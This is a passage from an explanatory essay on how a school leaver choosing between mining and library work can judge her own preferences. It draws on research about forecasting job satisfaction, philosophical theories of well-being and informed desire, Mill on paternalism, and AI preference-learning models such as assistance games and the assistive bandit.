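If some of the eight men were charming and others were rude, most women would agree about them. With *A* at 4 and *T* at 1, the correlation is 0.8, and one woman's report is a very good guide for another woman. Tastes in jobs may vary as much as tastes in durian. With *A* at 1 and *T* at 4, the correlation is only 0.2. Averaging the reports of ten people would raise it to 0.38, but no number of reports could raise it above 0.45, because the school leaver would learn from them only about the job's general appeal. She would do better with reports from people who share her tastes, if she can identify them.

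She also needs to ask the right miners. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* recommends that someone considering a cruise ask a person who has just got off the boat. By the same reasoning, her cousin's account of how last week's shifts felt is more useful than a retired miner's memories. But everyone she meets at the pit gate still works there, so she should also look for people who quit.

The women who made the better predictions had only another woman's report to rely on. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe this method as setting imagination aside entirely and relying on the feelings of people who are having the experience now. The school leaver has visited the library since childhood and can't easily set aside her own picture of it, so a librarian's report may influence her less than it should.

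### Why people resist letting data decide

*Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) begins with a joke about a behavioural economist agonising over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she teaches decision-making, and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight each one and add them up. "For God's sake," she shouts, "this is serious!"

The psychologist Paul Bloom and L. A. Paul agree that people gladly use ratings and survey results as information but dislike letting them make an important decision. They suggest that people want autonomy, which means making the choice themselves, and perhaps authenticity, by which they mean choosing after accurately imagining each possible life. They suspect that doubts about whether the information is useful have little to do with it, since nobody would love the hotels that everyone else hates.

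Bloom and Paul disagree about authenticity. Suppose an AI system gives an economist figures for how much people similar to her enjoyed each job she is considering, and leaves the decision to her. Bloom thinks she would be comfortable with this. Paul thinks she would not, because the figures leave out much of what matters about each life, and because the job would change the person who judges it. If dentistry makes people happier than playing the piano, a pianist who retrains as a dentist may be happier only because her new preferences are easier to satisfy.

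Bloom replies that data can cover more than happiness. There is some evidence that parents have fewer pleasant experiences than other people but find their lives more meaningful, and a survey can measure both. This seems to answer the complaint that numbers leave things out. The economist still wouldn't know how much a change in her own values should count, but imagining the two jobs more vividly wouldn't settle that either.

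The speed-dating experiment casts some doubt on a view Bloom and Paul share. The students and the judges expected the profile and photograph to produce more accurate predictions, and they were wrong. At least some of the resistance to other people's reports may therefore be an ordinary mistake about what works, which evidence could correct. Bloom and Paul say that whether people care about authenticity needs further research.

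### Interests at eighteen and satisfaction later

Careers advisers often rely on interest questionnaires, which ask how much a person would like various activities, such as repairing an engine or helping someone with a problem. Many of these use the psychologist John Holland's six types of interest. Mining belongs mainly to the "realistic" type, which covers practical work with tools and machines, while library work is more a mixture of types.

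*The Stability of Vocational Interests from Early Adolescence to Middle Adulthood* (Low, Yoon and colleagues, 2005) pooled 66 studies that followed people over time, covering ages 12 to 40. It examined whether the people most interested in an activity were still the most interested years later, and whether each person's pattern of interests stayed the same. Interests were moderately stable throughout adolescence, became much more stable between about 18 and 22, and remained so for the next two decades.

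This is consistent with the evidence that people underestimate change. Many individuals can change even when interests are fairly stable overall, and if everyone's interest in machinery fell by the same amount with age, their ranking would stay the same. But the stability of interests suggests that the school leaver's broad liking for practical work is more durable than her taste in music. She is choosing at about the age when interests become more settled, so a questionnaire at 22 would probably be a better guide than one at 16.

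Stable interests are useful for choosing a job only if people are more satisfied in jobs that match those interests. *Interest Fit and Job Satisfaction* (2020), a meta-analysis by Hoff, Song and colleagues of 105 studies with 39,602 participants, found a correlation of 0.19 between fit and satisfaction. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the better-matched of two randomly chosen workers will also be the more satisfied one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if fit and satisfaction were unrelated.

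The correlation may understate how much fit matters to someone choosing between very different jobs. People who would hate mining mostly avoid it or leave early, so surveys of miners include few people who are very poorly suited to the work. Pay, colleagues and managers also affect satisfaction, and interest questionnaires don't measure them. Comparing different people in different jobs also cannot show how satisfied the same person would be in each of two jobs.

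An employer can give recruits more specific information through a realistic job preview, which describes the bad parts of the work as well as the good. A mine, for example, might show applicants a film in which miners complain about the dust and the early shift. In a 1998 meta-analysis of 40 studies, Jean Phillips found that previews lowered people's initial expectations and slightly reduced the number who later left.

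It is also unclear whether job previews work by helping people predict their own reactions. Earnest, Allen and Landis concluded in a 2011 meta-analysis that previews reduce turnover mainly by making the employer seem honest. A recruit who stays at a mine because her employer was honest about the dust may have been no better than other recruits at predicting how much she would mind it. Her staying also doesn't show that she is satisfied, since she may have nowhere else to go.

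### Learning by trying, and leaving

The trial-year calculation assumed that people learn what suits them by doing it, and two studies of students support this. In *Discovering One's Talent* (2011), the economist Ofer Malamud compared graduates from England, where students usually choose a single subject before university, with graduates from Scotland, where they usually study several for two years before specialising.

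Malamud found that English graduates switched to work unrelated to their degree more often than Scottish graduates, even though they had spent longer on their subject and so gave up more training by switching. If university only taught skills, the English should have switched less often. The result is what we would expect if students also learn what suits them by sampling several subjects, as Scottish students do, because more of the English would then choose badly. Malamud concluded that the benefit of a better match was large enough to outweigh the loss of specialised skills.

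The comparison can't entirely rule out that other differences between the two countries explain the result. Malamud observed which jobs people took, so the result is about revealed preference and doesn't show that the Scottish graduates were happier. Still, it is evidence that people are less likely to reverse a choice they make later, after trying some of the options.

For *A Major in Science?* (2014), Todd and Ralph Stinebrickner repeatedly surveyed students at Berea College in Kentucky, starting when the students arrived. New students were as open to mathematics and science as to any other group of subjects, but many moved away from them after getting much lower grades than they had expected. These students had learned that they were less able at science than they thought, not that they were unwilling to work hard.

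The study covered one small college, Berea, which admits mainly students from poorer families. But the result suggests that a trial year would teach the school leaver something about her abilities. She might like the idea of mining and like the crew, but find that she can't do the job well. Asking what a job feels like won't reveal this, though a practical test might.

People who try a job must also be willing to leave it. The economist Steven Levitt studied this in *Heads or Tails* (2021), using a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. They tossed it more than 20,000 times, over questions from trivial ones to whether to quit a job or end a relationship. For important decisions, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change. Six months later, they were also happier and more satisfied with their decision than people whose coin came up for keeping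 things as they were.

Because the coin assigned the advice at random, the result can't be explained by happier people being more willing to change. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. But the participants were volunteers who reported their own happiness, and many of them didn't answer the later surveys. They had also found the decision so hard that they were willing to toss a coin, so the result doesn't show that a miner who has never thought of leaving would be happier elsewhere. It is a reason for the school leaver to quit, though, if she has spent months of her trial year wondering whether she should.

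### Satisfaction, preference and one person's case

These studies measured different things. The tenure and election studies measured happiness or feelings about an event, Hoff and colleagues measured job satisfaction, and Levitt measured happiness and satisfaction with a decision. The interest questionnaires and the questions about favourite music recorded stated preferences. Malamud's graduates and the recruits who stayed after a job preview revealed their preferences through their actions, though only among the jobs available to them.

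Good evidence about how happy people will be in a job can be poor evidence about which job they will prefer. Gilbert and colleagues reasonably assumed that assistant professors almost never want to be refused tenure, yet people who had failed to get it were nearly as happy as people who had succeeded. This doesn't show that they were wrong to want tenure, which also offers security and the freedom to choose one's research. Similarly, a school leaver could not tell which of two jobs to prefer from a forecast that she would be equally happy in either.

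The studies are also much better for predicting what happens to groups than what will happen to the school leaver. If the mine hires fifty people a year, its owners can use an interest questionnaire to recruit a workforce that is slightly more satisfied on average, without knowing which individual predictions are wrong. At a correlation of 0.19, even someone whose interests fit her job better than those of 98 people in 100 should expect to be more satisfied than only about 65 in 100. High scores on practical interests and low scores on clerical ones give the school leaver a reason to look at the mine first, but many people with the same scores will dislike it.

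## Whether stated preferences show what is good for a person

When the counsellor asks again, the school leaver says she would rather be a librarian. Suppose she means it and isn't just trying to please her mother. Being a librarian might then be better for her simply because she prefers it. Or something else, such as happiness, might make her life go well, and her preference might only be evidence of which job would give her more of it.

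Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, distinguishes between desires grounding a person's good and desires tracking it. If desires of the right sort ground her good, a thing is good for her because she desires it. If they only track her good, they may indicate what is good for her but don't make it good, just as a watch may show the right time but doesn't make it the right time.

A person's preference for a job might be evidence that the job is good for her, or it might be what makes the job good for her. The difference matters most if she has picked the wrong job. Her preference can be wrong if it is only evidence. It can't be wrong in that way on the second view, but she has many preferences, some of them ill-informed, and supporters of that view have to say which ones count.

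### What the theories of well-being make of her answer

On the simplest desire theory, a person is better off to the extent that she gets what she wants at the time. A school leaver's stated preference would then settle which occupation was better for her until she changed her mind, which she might do soon after starting work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains why a desire theorist should consider her whole life instead. But an example from Derek Parfit shows that the theorist can't just add up all the desires that a life satisfies. In it, a free and plentiful drug gives its users no pleasure, but they crave it every morning and suffer if they go without. Nobody has a reason to start taking the drug just to satisfy those cravings. Likewise, a job in a mine would leave the school leaver desperate for a wash and a cold drink after every shift, but satisfying those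 desires is hardly a reason to take the job.

The theorist can give priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, and "I would rather be a librarian" may express one. But an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood may choose to stay in the monastery rather than become a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of those other lives. He might well have had a better life outside. The school leaver knows more about mining than the monk does about gardening, but her preference also rests on too little knowledge of the alternative.

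Some philosophers still think that actual desires are what count. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) rejects the usual reasons for replacing them with better-informed ones. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, relies on what a person wants for its own sake. If the school leaver wants quiet and the library turns out to be noisy, she was wrong about how to get quiet, but she did want it. This approach works well for desires a person already has, but it is less helpful for the monk, who may have had no desire that gardening would satisfy until he tried it.

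Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so they would treat the school leaver's stated preference as a forecast of how an occupation would make her feel. People often forecast their feelings inaccurately, and a hedonist would replace her forecast with a better one if it were available. Critics object that a good life takes more than good feelings. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked without their knowing that they were on it. It could make the school leaver feel that she was helping a man find the form he needed to keep his house. If she would refuse to plug in, she probably wants to help people, and not only to feel that she has.

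Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and not only because people enjoy or want them. Such a theorist might think that the library offers more knowledge and the mine closer friendships, and would learn little about either from the school leaver's answer. Critics call these theories elitist because they can imply that a life is good for someone who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some theorists therefore say that the listed goods benefit a person only if she also wants or enjoys them. On that view her preference matters again, since a crew's friendship would not benefit her if she neither wanted nor enjoyed it.

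The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues against desire theories using Aristotle's remark that people want things because they think them good, rather than the other way round. The school leaver wants to be a librarian partly because she thinks it worthwhile to help people find things out, and if someone convinced her that it wasn't, she would probably lose interest. That part of her preference seems to track what she thinks is good. But she also likes quiet, and it is much less obvious that she came to like it because she judged it good.

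Economists often measure how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare can't consist in satisfying preferences, because people don't always prefer what is best for themselves, and even when they try to, false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, suggests that preferences can still be evidence of well-being, whichever theory of well-being is right. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) replies that more work is needed to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough to serve as such evidence.

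How good the evidence is depends on how likely the school leaver would have been to say the same thing if the mine were better for her. Suppose that of every 100 school leavers who would do better in the library, 75 say "librarian". Of every 100 who would do better in the mine, 50 also say it, perhaps because it sounds more respectable. If each job was equally likely to be the better one before she spoke, the probability that the library is better for her is now

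0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.6.

Suppose a school leaver says she would prefer to be a librarian. Her answer is no evidence that the job would be good for her if school leavers who would do better in a library say "librarian" just as often as those who would not. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist might estimate these frequencies differently, since they disagree about which school leavers would do better there.

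### Railton's adviser

Informed-desire theorists deal with the monk by counting the desires he would have if he knew what each life was like. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a detailed version. Applied to the school leaver, it runs:

1. Take her as she is at eighteen, with her actual tastes, abilities and circumstances.
2. Imagine another version of her, the adviser, who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in her reasoning about how to get what she wants.
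3. Ask the adviser what she would want the school leaver to want, supposing she were to find herself in the school leaver's place.
4. Whatever would satisfy a want of that kind is good for the school leaver.

The adviser gives advice rather than reporting what she wants for herself, because her own wants may not help someone who knows less. In an essay on the online forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know. Likewise, the adviser has no need to visit the mine, but she may still want the school leaver to go.

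Railton illustrates the account with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie's adviser knows this and would want him to want clear liquids instead, even knowing how little he would enjoy them. Another traveller, Tad, has the same illness but wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. Tad may have known the standard treatment or may just have been lucky. The school leaver could be lucky in the same way, and say "librarian" for a silly reason when that is the better job for her.

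In Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks. The adviser's opinion follows from those facts. So the school leaver can treat her own answer as a guess at what an adviser who knew all the facts would tell her. That adviser might not choose between the jobs, because Railton allows that an adviser could find several lives equally appealing.

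She might also recommend something strange. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Many people doubt that this would be the best life for her. Railton doesn't discuss the grass-counter in *Moral Realism*, but he accepts that some people may need unappetising things to flourish, and he prefers to criticise such things on moral or aesthetic grounds.

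The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks a person's desires determine what is good for her should want an adviser. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the flat battery wouldn't matter. So a theorist who corrects the school leaver's desires before trusting them seems to admit that those desires only indicate what is good for her.

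Sobel answers that information makes a person's desire more truly a desire for the job. If she says "librarian" because she pictures long afternoons of reading, she wants a different job from the one librarians do. Her desire is for the actual work only if it would persist once she knew what the work is like. This seems a good reply, and it explains why an adviser needs to know what the jobs are like, including how it feels to do them.

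Philosophers still disagree about whether something can benefit a person who doesn't want it but would if fully informed. Sobel thinks that if he would love pineapple once he tasted it, eating some would benefit him even though he has no wish to try it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy maintains that on a genuine desire theory, he must actually want the pineapple to benefit from getting it. On that view, a counsellor who talked a school leaver into mining would have done her no good until she came to want the job, even if she would have chosen it at once with full information.

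### Whether anyone could be the adviser

All this assumes that one person could know what each working life is like to live. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the approach is unworkable, though by 2009 he considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. His argument starts from the claims that people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

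His own example is first kisses. Someone who had tried many of her possible first kisses could no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would. The adviser has the same problem with jobs. If she spends forty years in the mine before starting at the library, she arrives as an old miner and may find the reading room wonderfully clean or unbearably slow. The school leaver would start there at eighteen, with only school to compare it with. If the adviser worked at the library first, she would have the same problem when she started at the mine.

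The adviser could instead live one life, forget it, live the other, forget that too, and then get both sets of memories back. That way, she would begin each job as a real eighteen-year-old would. According to crazy88 and the co-author, Sobel thinks this still fails. Suddenly remembering a life from a new point of view may be very unlike living it, so the adviser might misjudge both lives. The process might also drive her mad. Or she might become so used to her own perfection that she thought any ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might judge life after a severe brain injury against life before it.

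Sobel also objects that a person would have too many advisers, because her outlook changes over time. A fully informed version of her at eighteen may disagree with one at fifty. Choosing either seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other. The same difficulty arises when a job changes what a person wants.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Versions of the person who have developed in different ways would vote and make deals with one another, and nobody would need to forget anything. But no member would have lived every life. If the miners in the school leaver's parliament all voted for the mine and the librarians for the library, the result would depend on how many of each had seats. The essay accepts that members may misjudge what they haven't experienced, and that whoever sets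 up the parliament would have to select them carefully.

It would be easier for the adviser to say which of the two lives felt better while she was living it than which she would want for the school leaver. She would have to compare the lives from memory, as people often do with ice creams they can't taste at the same moment. If her memory were accurate, her own values should make little difference to her answer. This would suit a hedonist, but it wouldn't rescue Railton's account, because the adviser would be reporting how each life felt, and the school leaver may care about other things.

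Connie Rosati thinks that choosing between lives differs from choosing between ice creams, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Eating licorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change her character so completely from one to the other that she might have no character of her own left with which to prefer either.

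Rosati also argues that the school leaver might have no reason to care what the adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it. If the adviser knows from experience how much a crew's loyalty can matter, she may want the school leaver to have it. But the school leaver has never cared for teams and may be unmoved by what the adviser wants for her.

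Railton has a partial answer, since the adviser has to imagine being in the school leaver's place, with the school leaver's tastes. But he concedes that the adviser may be psychologically unable to set her own desires aside, and compares this to how asking people about their preferences can alter them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to another of Rosati's arguments, that a person's ideals may conflict with her present motives. He would count the ideals among her motives. If the school leaver dislikes teams but wishes she were more loyal, the adviser's concern for loyalty would then match a motive she already has. If she has no such wish, Rosati's objection still stands.

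Norlin thinks Rosati shows that an all-knowing adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He adds that her objections apply only to advisers who know everything, and that Rosati might accept one who knew as much as the person being advised could know. The school leaver could learn much more than she knows now and still be the same person.

How serious the objections are depends on the adviser's role. If her verdict defines what is good for the school leaver, then nothing would count as good for the school leaver in any case where no such adviser could exist. If the adviser only helps the school leaver find out what is good for her, an imperfect adviser is still useful, as a well-informed aunt would be. Mining and library work also probably have more in common than Rosati's two lives, since a miner and a librarian can both be kind, and both know what it is to be tired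 and bored.

### Asking someone who has done both jobs

No one can spend a whole working life in each of two jobs, but someone may have worked for years in both. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the more valuable of two pleasures is the one that all or nearly all people who know both prefer, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides. Sobel thinks this rule helped inspire later accounts of fully informed desire.

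Mill wanted to show that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Bentham had valued pleasures mainly by their intensity and duration. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the faint pleasures of an oyster would add up to more than a fulfilling human life if the oyster lived long enough. Mill could say that anyone who knew both kinds of pleasure would choose the human life. (Nobody has been an oyster, of course, so his judges would have to make do with the simpler human pleasures.)

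Suppose Sheila worked at a mine for eleven years, has now worked at a library for nine, and prefers the library. She would be a better judge if she had started both jobs in the same condition. In Sobel's careful ice cream test, tasters clean their palates between flavours, are equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. Sheila couldn't remove the effects of eleven years of noise before starting at the library. She was also eighteen when she started mining and twenty-nine when she changed jobs. She left partly to be home with her father in the evenings, and Mill would want to know which job she preferred apart from that duty to him.

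The library may have another worker, Doreen, who did the jobs in the opposite order and has since gone back to visit her old colleagues. Sheila rates the mine 6 and the library 8, and Doreen rates the library 5 and the mine 7. Let *d* be how much better the library is than the mine, and *b* be the advantage that a job gets from coming second. If both numbers are the same for the two women, then

*d* + *b* = 2 for Sheila, and *d* − *b* = −2 for Doreen,

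so *d* is 0 and *b* is 2. The jobs are equally good, and each woman prefers the one she did second. But the ratings would be exactly the same if the order made no difference and Sheila simply had a librarian's temperament and Doreen a miner's. The school leaver can't tell which explanation is right from the ratings alone.

Asking more people who have done both jobs might not help. People who love their first job tend to stay in it, so they never try the second. Many who change jobs do so because they disliked the first one, so they will tend to prefer the second. The best people to ask would be those who had to move for some other reason, such as because their mine closed.

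Mill worried that judges could lose their competence, because he thought people with no time or opportunity for higher pleasures could lose the capacity to enjoy them. If Sheila had come out of the mine too tired and deaf to enjoy a quiet room full of books, the school leaver would have learned little from her preference for mining about how the library feels to someone who can still enjoy it.

The school leaver will learn more from Sheila if she asks about more than which job Sheila preferred. Sheila can say what she got used to in each job and what still annoyed her after five years. She can also say which of her own traits made the difference, such as a dislike of taking orders, and the school leaver can then consider whether she shares them. The counsellor could then judge the preference "I would rather be a librarian" by whether the school leaver still holds it after the conversation.

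### Who should decide

Suppose the school leaver talks to Sheila and still says "librarian", but the counsellor thinks she would do better in the mine. He might conclude that he should overrule her for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued against such interference partly because people usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, so outsiders who interfere will often do it wrongly.

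Even an adviser with better judgement than hers would often be wrong. Her answer made it 60% likely that the library was better for her. Say the counsellor picks the better job for 70 school leavers in 100, and his mistakes have nothing to do with theirs. Once he has said "mine", the probability that the mine is better for her is

(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

If he overruled every school leaver in her position, he would put about 39 in 100 of them in the wrong job. If the gap between the better and the worse job is the same size either way, overruling her gains her only about 22% of that gap on average. Her resentment at losing the choice could easily outweigh that gain. If he were right only 56 times in 100, the probability that the mine was better would be about 46%, and he should not overrule her even if she didn't mind.

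The other people who might decide for her also have their own interests. The mine's owners may be short of recruits, and her mother may want her to stay clean and safe and live at home.

Autonomy can be a reason to defer to a person's choice of occupation even when somebody else knows better what would suit her. Some objective-list theorists include autonomy on their list because they think living by one's own informed reflection is itself good for a person. On this view, forcing her to work in a mine would do her some harm even if the work turned out to suit her. Others think she has a right to choose even if choosing isn't good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a very elitist theory of well-being and still forbid all paternalistic interference, and that Mill's position may have been close to this.

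She also has to live with the result, including getting up for the early shift. If she picked the job herself, she can treat a bad year as her own mistake and try something else, whereas if the counsellor picked it, she has a grievance against him. By thirty she may wish somebody had stopped her, and her older self had no say in the choice, but this is a better argument for making the job easy to leave than for letting the counsellor choose it.

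Others can defer to the school leaver's preference and still tell her facts that bear on it. Mill thought that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If falling is only a risk, Mill thought that others should warn him and let him choose. Similarly, a doctor who finds that coal dust would damage the school leaver's lungs should make sure she knows this before she signs on at the mine. Mill meant his principle for adults, so it applies to her more clearly at eighteen than it would have at sixteen.

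Her right to choose is a reason for the counsellor to respect her answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is correct. If she asks him which job would be better for her and he says it's up to her, he hasn't answered her question. He could tell her that his guess is the mine, explain why, admit that he is wrong about three times in ten, and still help her apply to the library if she still chooses it.

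## What an AI system can infer from the preferences people state

The school leaver might ask an AI system instead of a counsellor. The system may have far more information about mining and library work than the counsellor does, but it has very little about her. If she says she would rather be a librarian, it has to work out how much this shows about which job would suit her.

As in the trial-year calculation, a year in the library is worth 5 to her. A year in the mine is worth 9 if mining suits her and 2 if it doesn't.

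### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a machine learns what a person wants while it helps her. Both of them aim at the same reward, which is a score for how well things go by her preferences. Russell describes the basic version, which runs like this:

1. The person has a reward function, a rule that gives a score to everything that might happen. She knows the rule and the machine doesn't.
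2. The machine starts with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function she might have.
3. She acts. She might make a choice, give an order or say what she prefers.
4. The machine considers how likely she would have been to do this under each reward function, and raises the probability of the functions that made it likely.
5. The machine does whatever it expects to bring the most reward over the rest of the game, and a new round begins.

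*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the machine learns in the fourth step depends on the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. She may also act differently because the machine is there. For example, someone who cares a great deal about quiet might turn down a slightly noisy job mainly to teach the machine how much she cares.

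The number of possible preferences is no longer much of an obstacle. Earlier researchers mostly studied games with at most about ten possible reward functions, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method for a game with about 10^400.

The school leaver doesn't know her own reward function, because she doesn't know whether a year in the mine would score 9 or 2. Russell notes that researchers have extended the game to people like her, but it is still common to assume that people know their own reward function, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* assumes this too.

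### How much "library" tells the machine

Suppose the machine's prior probability that mining would suit her is 0.3. If mining would suit her, there is still a 0.6 probability that she says "library", since she has never been down a mine and the library sounds pleasanter. If mining wouldn't suit her, the probability is 0.9. Once she has said "library", the probability that mining would suit her is

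(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.22.

Her answer, "library", slightly lowers the probability that mining would suit her. If she had said "mine", that probability would have risen from 0.3 to about 0.63, because she is four times as likely to say "mine" if mining would suit her as if it would not. If she would say "library" with probability 0.9 whether or not mining would suit her, her answer would not change the machine's estimate.

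Systems that learn from people's choices usually allow for mistakes, but of another kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability that a person makes a choice with expected utility *U* is proportional to

e^(β*U*),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best.

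If the machine assumes that the school leaver knows what each job is worth to her, no value of β fits her answers. Even at β = 0, the model predicts that she will name the better job half the time, but if mining suits her, she names the wrong one 60% of the time. If β is set so that she says "library" with probability 0.9 when the library is better, the model implies that she would say it only about 5% of the time if mining suited her. Her answer would then lower the machine's probability that mining suits her from 0.3 to about 0.02, when it should fall only to 0.22.

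That difference can change the machine's advice. With a cost of 20 for leaving the mine after a trial year, the trial was worth making at any probability above 12.6%. A machine should suggest the trial if it allows for her not knowing her own tastes, but it would recommend the library without a trial if it assumed she knew them.

To estimate the 0.6 and the 0.9, the machine could compare what earlier school leavers said with how they liked the work. But it could check this only for those who became miners, and they may differ from those who said "library" and meant it. It can't get the figures from behaviour alone either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that someone who always picks what she likes best behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what she likes least, and that favouring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out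 the second. The machine therefore needs some assumptions about how people come to say what they say, and psychologists can supply these better than the school leaver can.

An AI system might learn more about a school leaver's preferences from her choices than from what she says. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries and also wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. About half conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter through their instructions, and for the rest it made no difference. But people who choose between lotteries generally know what money is like, and a school leaver has made no earlier choices between jobs for an AI system to study.

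An observer can also learn more from decisions made under uncertainty than from clear ones, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who certainly has no disease, so letting that traveller go reveals nothing about the decision-maker. If the traveller has some symptoms, the decision reveals how the decision-maker weighs freedom against public health.

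If the school leaver could never leave the mine, she needed a probability of about 43% that she would prefer the job before taking it. That threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 4), because she would lose 3 a year by wrongly taking the job and 4 by wrongly refusing it. An observer who watched her accept jobs above that figure and refuse jobs below it could infer how she weighs the two mistakes. But the observer would need to know the probabilities she was acting on and see many decisions near the threshold, and few people choose an occupation more than a handful of times. The method would also reveal only how much she minds each mistake, so she still would not know whether she would prefer the job.

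### Helping someone who is still finding out

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) replaces the person who knows her reward function with one who learns it by trying things. In each round of this bandit problem, the person asks for one of several options, and the machine gives her either that option or a different one. She then finds out how much reward the option brings. The machine can't see the reward and has to infer it from what she asks for next.

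If the school leaver knew her tastes and only occasionally asked for the wrong job, the machine could give her whatever she asked for most often, and it would make only a limited number of mistakes however long the game lasted. Chan and colleagues prove that the same method can fail for ever with someone who is still learning her tastes. Suppose she knows what the library is worth to her and starts in the mine. After a bad first month she asks for the library, and keeps asking for it. The machine soon gives her nothing else, so neither of them discovers that the bad month was a fluke.

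A machine designed for a person who is still learning what she likes can avoid settling on a worse option by occasionally giving her each option again, at longer and longer intervals. If she always leans towards whichever option has gone best on average so far, she and the machine will eventually settle on the best one.

Chan and colleagues tested whether a machine could help simulated people who were still learning their own tastes. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds with four options, and each option paid either 1 or 0 with a probability nobody knew at the start. The simulated people followed five different learning strategies, one of them close to ideal. A machine with a correct model of how a person learned improved the results for every strategy except the near-ideal one. When the machine's model treated people as already knowing their tastes, the results were worse than with no help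 for all but one of the strategies. For example, people who usually picked the option with the best record so far gained about 2.1 points with the correct model and lost about 4 with the other.

The exception is a strategy that researchers use to model how people behave in bandit problems. When simulated people followed it, the mistaken machine still helped them, though only about half as much as the correct one. The damage to real people might therefore be smaller than the other results suggest.

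In simulations, the people who learned best on their own were not always the easiest for an AI system to help. Some simulated people followed a crude strategy of staying with an option after a success and switching after a failure. Someone who does this without help never stops making mistakes, because even the best option sometimes fails. But her next request always shows the system whether the last option succeeded, so the system can work out which option is best for her. With help, these simulated people did almost as well as the best unaided learner. If the same holds for jobs, the school leaver would benefit from telling the system about each bad day, even if she hasn't decided what it means.

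In a variant where the machine moved first, it learned to work in three stages. It gave the person a fair sample of the options, then let her choose, and finally settled on what seemed to be her favourite. A counsellor could copy the first two stages by arranging a few weeks in each workplace and then asking her again, though she couldn't try four occupations over 50 rounds. The third stage is harder to defend for a career, because the machine would be overriding her requests and would have to be much more reliable than the counsellor who is wrong three times in ten.

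A person can form some preferences about a job without trying it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) divides product features into three types, according to what a buyer needs in order to form a preference about them. For a search feature, such as price, asking the buyer is enough. For an experience feature, the buyer needs examples, because people know what they like only when they see it. For a credence feature, the buyer needs an explanation. In a job, the wage might be a search feature, the company of a crew an experience feature, and the pension rules a credence feature.

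Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. (In a related test with simulated shoppers, none of five language models led more than 56% to the right item.) Asking the school leaver more questions about the crew would therefore be less useful than letting her meet it. But the study recorded only whether people could state a preference after this help, and they might change their minds after wearing the sweater for a week.

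We can also relax the assumption by supposing that she can compare options but can't find the good ones. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the person sends the machine a set of her choices, and it looks for something better than her present situation. This might help if the best job for her were one she had never thought of, such as surveying for the mine. It would help much less if the choices she sent were guesses about work she had never done.

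### When the machine or the job changes her tastes

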